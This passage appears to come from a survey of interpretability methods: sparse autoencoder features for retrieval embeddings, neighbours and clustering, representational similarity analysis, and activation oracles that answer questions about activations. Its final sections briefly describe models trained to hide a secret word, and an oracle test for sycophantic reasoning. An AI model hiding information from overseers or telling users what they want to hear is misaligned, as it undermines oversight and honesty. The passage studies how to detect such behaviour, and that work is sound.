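Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, tried this on SimLM, a model that turns search queries and passages into vectors. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about 32 active features per passage and had GPT-4.1 mini describe each feature from the passages that activated it most.

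Features active on nearly every passage say little about any one of them, so the researchers multiplied each activation by

log(number of passages / (1 + number of passages on which the feature is active)).

For a passage about prices in the 1960s, this lowered "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" from 4.94 to 0.00 and raised "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" from 0.90 to 5.80.

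Six graduate students in machine learning then saw descriptions and weighted activations of features from one passage, and had to pick that passage out of ten. The other nine were chosen at random, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The students did this for 600 passages and were right 94.3% of the time.

This shows that the descriptions together carry a lot of information about the passage, but one good description can be enough to choose among random passages. Suppose a single description is accurate and fits one passage in 50, and all the others are useless. A person who picks at random from the passages that fit will be right with probability

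(1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>) / (10 × 0.02) ≈ 0.91.

With two accurate and independent descriptions of this kind, the figure is above 0.99.

*Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (Kang, Wang and Xiong, 2024) includes an example of how a wrong description can go unnoticed. It concerns a passage about how much divorce lawyers charge per hour. The descriptions of the passage's five strongest features begin with "cost", "time", "government", "tennis" and "health". The fourth reads in full "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions", so this feature seems to mix two meanings of "court". A reader could still match the list to the passage from the first three descriptions.

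A stricter test would use passages with similar vectors as the alternatives. Replacing one description at a time with a random feature's description would show which descriptions people rely on.

Park and colleagues also showed people a query, two passages and the feature descriptions, and asked them to predict which passage SimLM had ranked higher. In one version, SimLM had ranked a passage labelled irrelevant above the correct one, so anyone who judged by relevance alone would tend to choose wrongly. People still predicted the ranking correctly 92.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

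This kind of reading shows what the vector for one input contains, even if no feature is clear by itself. It can't confirm that each feature's name is correct, and it leaves out whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which was 19% of the variance here.

### Neighbours and clusters

A researcher can also read the inputs whose whole vectors are closest to a given one, without interpreting individual features. These neighbours show which inputs the network represents similarly, even if no coordinate has a meaning, as with "pear" in Murphy and colleagues' dense vectors.

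Nearest neighbours don't show why the inputs are similar. If the closest headlines to one about a tennis player's tax trial are about other athletes in court, the reason could be sport, crime or the style of court reporting. The neighbours found also depend on the collection, because every input has a nearest neighbour, even if nothing in the collection is much like it.

Clustering divides the whole collection into groups of inputs with similar vectors, which gives an overview that no single feature provides. But most clustering methods put each input in only one group, so a headline about both tennis and tax has to go under one or the other. They also return groups even when the vectors are spread uniformly, and the researcher usually has to choose the number of groups. A cluster's name therefore needs to be tested on held-out inputs, just as a feature's name does.

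### Comparing two tables of similarities

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, tests whether a network and people find the same inputs similar. It has three steps:

1. Calculate the similarity between the network's vectors for every pair of inputs, for example with the cosine, *f(x*<sub>i</sub>*)*·*f(x*<sub>j</sub>*)* / (‖*f(x*<sub>i</sub>*)*‖ ‖*f(x*<sub>j</sub>*)*‖).
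2. Have people rate the similarity of the same pairs.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two tables, usually on ranks, counting each pair once.

Rotating the vectors doesn't change the correlation, because a rotation preserves their lengths and dot products, and therefore every cosine in the table.

When the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, the cosine similarity is 0.62 for days one step apart, −0.22 for two steps and −0.90 for three. If people rate the similarity of pairs purely by how close the days are, the rank correlation between their ratings and the cosines is 1, and rotating the axes doesn't change it. This comparison recovers the weekly cycle, which no single coordinate could show, but we can't use it to work out what any coordinate means.

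The 21 pairs come from only seven days, so they aren't independent evidence. A fairer test is to shuffle the names of the days in one table and recalculate the correlation. Of the 5,040 possible orders, 14 keep all the distances the same (seven starting days and two directions), so a perfect match would occur by chance once in 360 shuffles.

The two tables can also correlate highly when they share little. Suppose people rate the similarity of every pair among ten animals and ten vehicles, with no ties, and rate every pair within a category as more similar than every pair across categories. A network that separates animals from vehicles but treats all animals alike and all vehicles alike would get a rank correlation of about 0.86 with those ratings. To find out whether a network also represents size or danger, the researcher has to compare the tables within each category or fit a direction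 for each attribute.

### Language models that answer questions about activations

Some questions, such as why a model is about to change its answer, don't correspond to a feature or a table of ratings. Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced LatentQA, which trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a wider range of tasks.

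The oracle, as they call it, reads a question preceded by placeholders, one for each activation vector. After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation *v* to the vector *h* at its placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖.

The roughly one million training examples included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of the words before or after the activations.

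Checking an oracle's answers is difficult because activations contain much of the input text. If the input mentions the United States and the question is about its currency, the oracle can recover the country's name from the activations and supply "dollar" from its own knowledge. The answer would be correct but wouldn't show that the model being studied had retrieved the currency.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this with six sets of factual questions. A Llama model trained with LatentQA averaged 64%, and so did an ordinary Llama model that saw only the input text and the question. They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and had an ordinary model answer from the reconstruction, which again gave an average of about 64%.

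When the two models had learned different facts, the describing model often answered from what it had learned itself. Its answer about a person's country of origin, for example, could be right about the person but wrong about what the other model had learned.

A better check is to ask for information that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that others had trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. Their oracle named the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that didn't contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracle could not have produced the correct answers by reconstructing the prompt, but it was wrong in most cases.

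Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026) tried to make activation oracles give fewer invented and vague answers. They split a model's written reasoning in two and trained the oracle on questions about the second part, chosen to be hard to answer from the text of the first. This and other changes raised the average score on their tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance.

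An oracle also answered each question about a secret word ten times. Its accuracy was 46.6% overall, but 94.3% on the 19.4% of questions where at least eight answers agreed. Disagreement among the answers is therefore a useful warning sign, though an oracle with a strong prior could repeat the same mistake.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the reconstruction explicit. One model turns an activation into text without access to any question, and another answers from that text alone, so readers can see what the answer is based on. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, this method scored 0.61, compared with 0.48 for LatentQA and 0.42 for an activation oracle. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because the model that judged the answers also supplied the method's training signal. Because the target is the original text, the score measures how much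 of the input the activation retains, not what the network has computed from it.

Natural language autoencoders, another recent method, train one model to describe an activation and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. Zhao and colleagues point out that a good reconstruction doesn't confirm each claim in the description, because it may need only the gist or may depend on a private code between the two models.

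Oracles can answer questions that nobody anticipated when choosing features or labels, but they don't provide a fixed quantity that a researcher can rank and check. Yes-or-no questions partly solve this, since the difference between the oracle's scores for "Yes" and "No" is one number for each input. Bauer and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning showed that the model was telling users what they wanted to hear. The original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it usually answered "No". Ranking the same inputs by the difference in scores gave an AUROC of 0.83.
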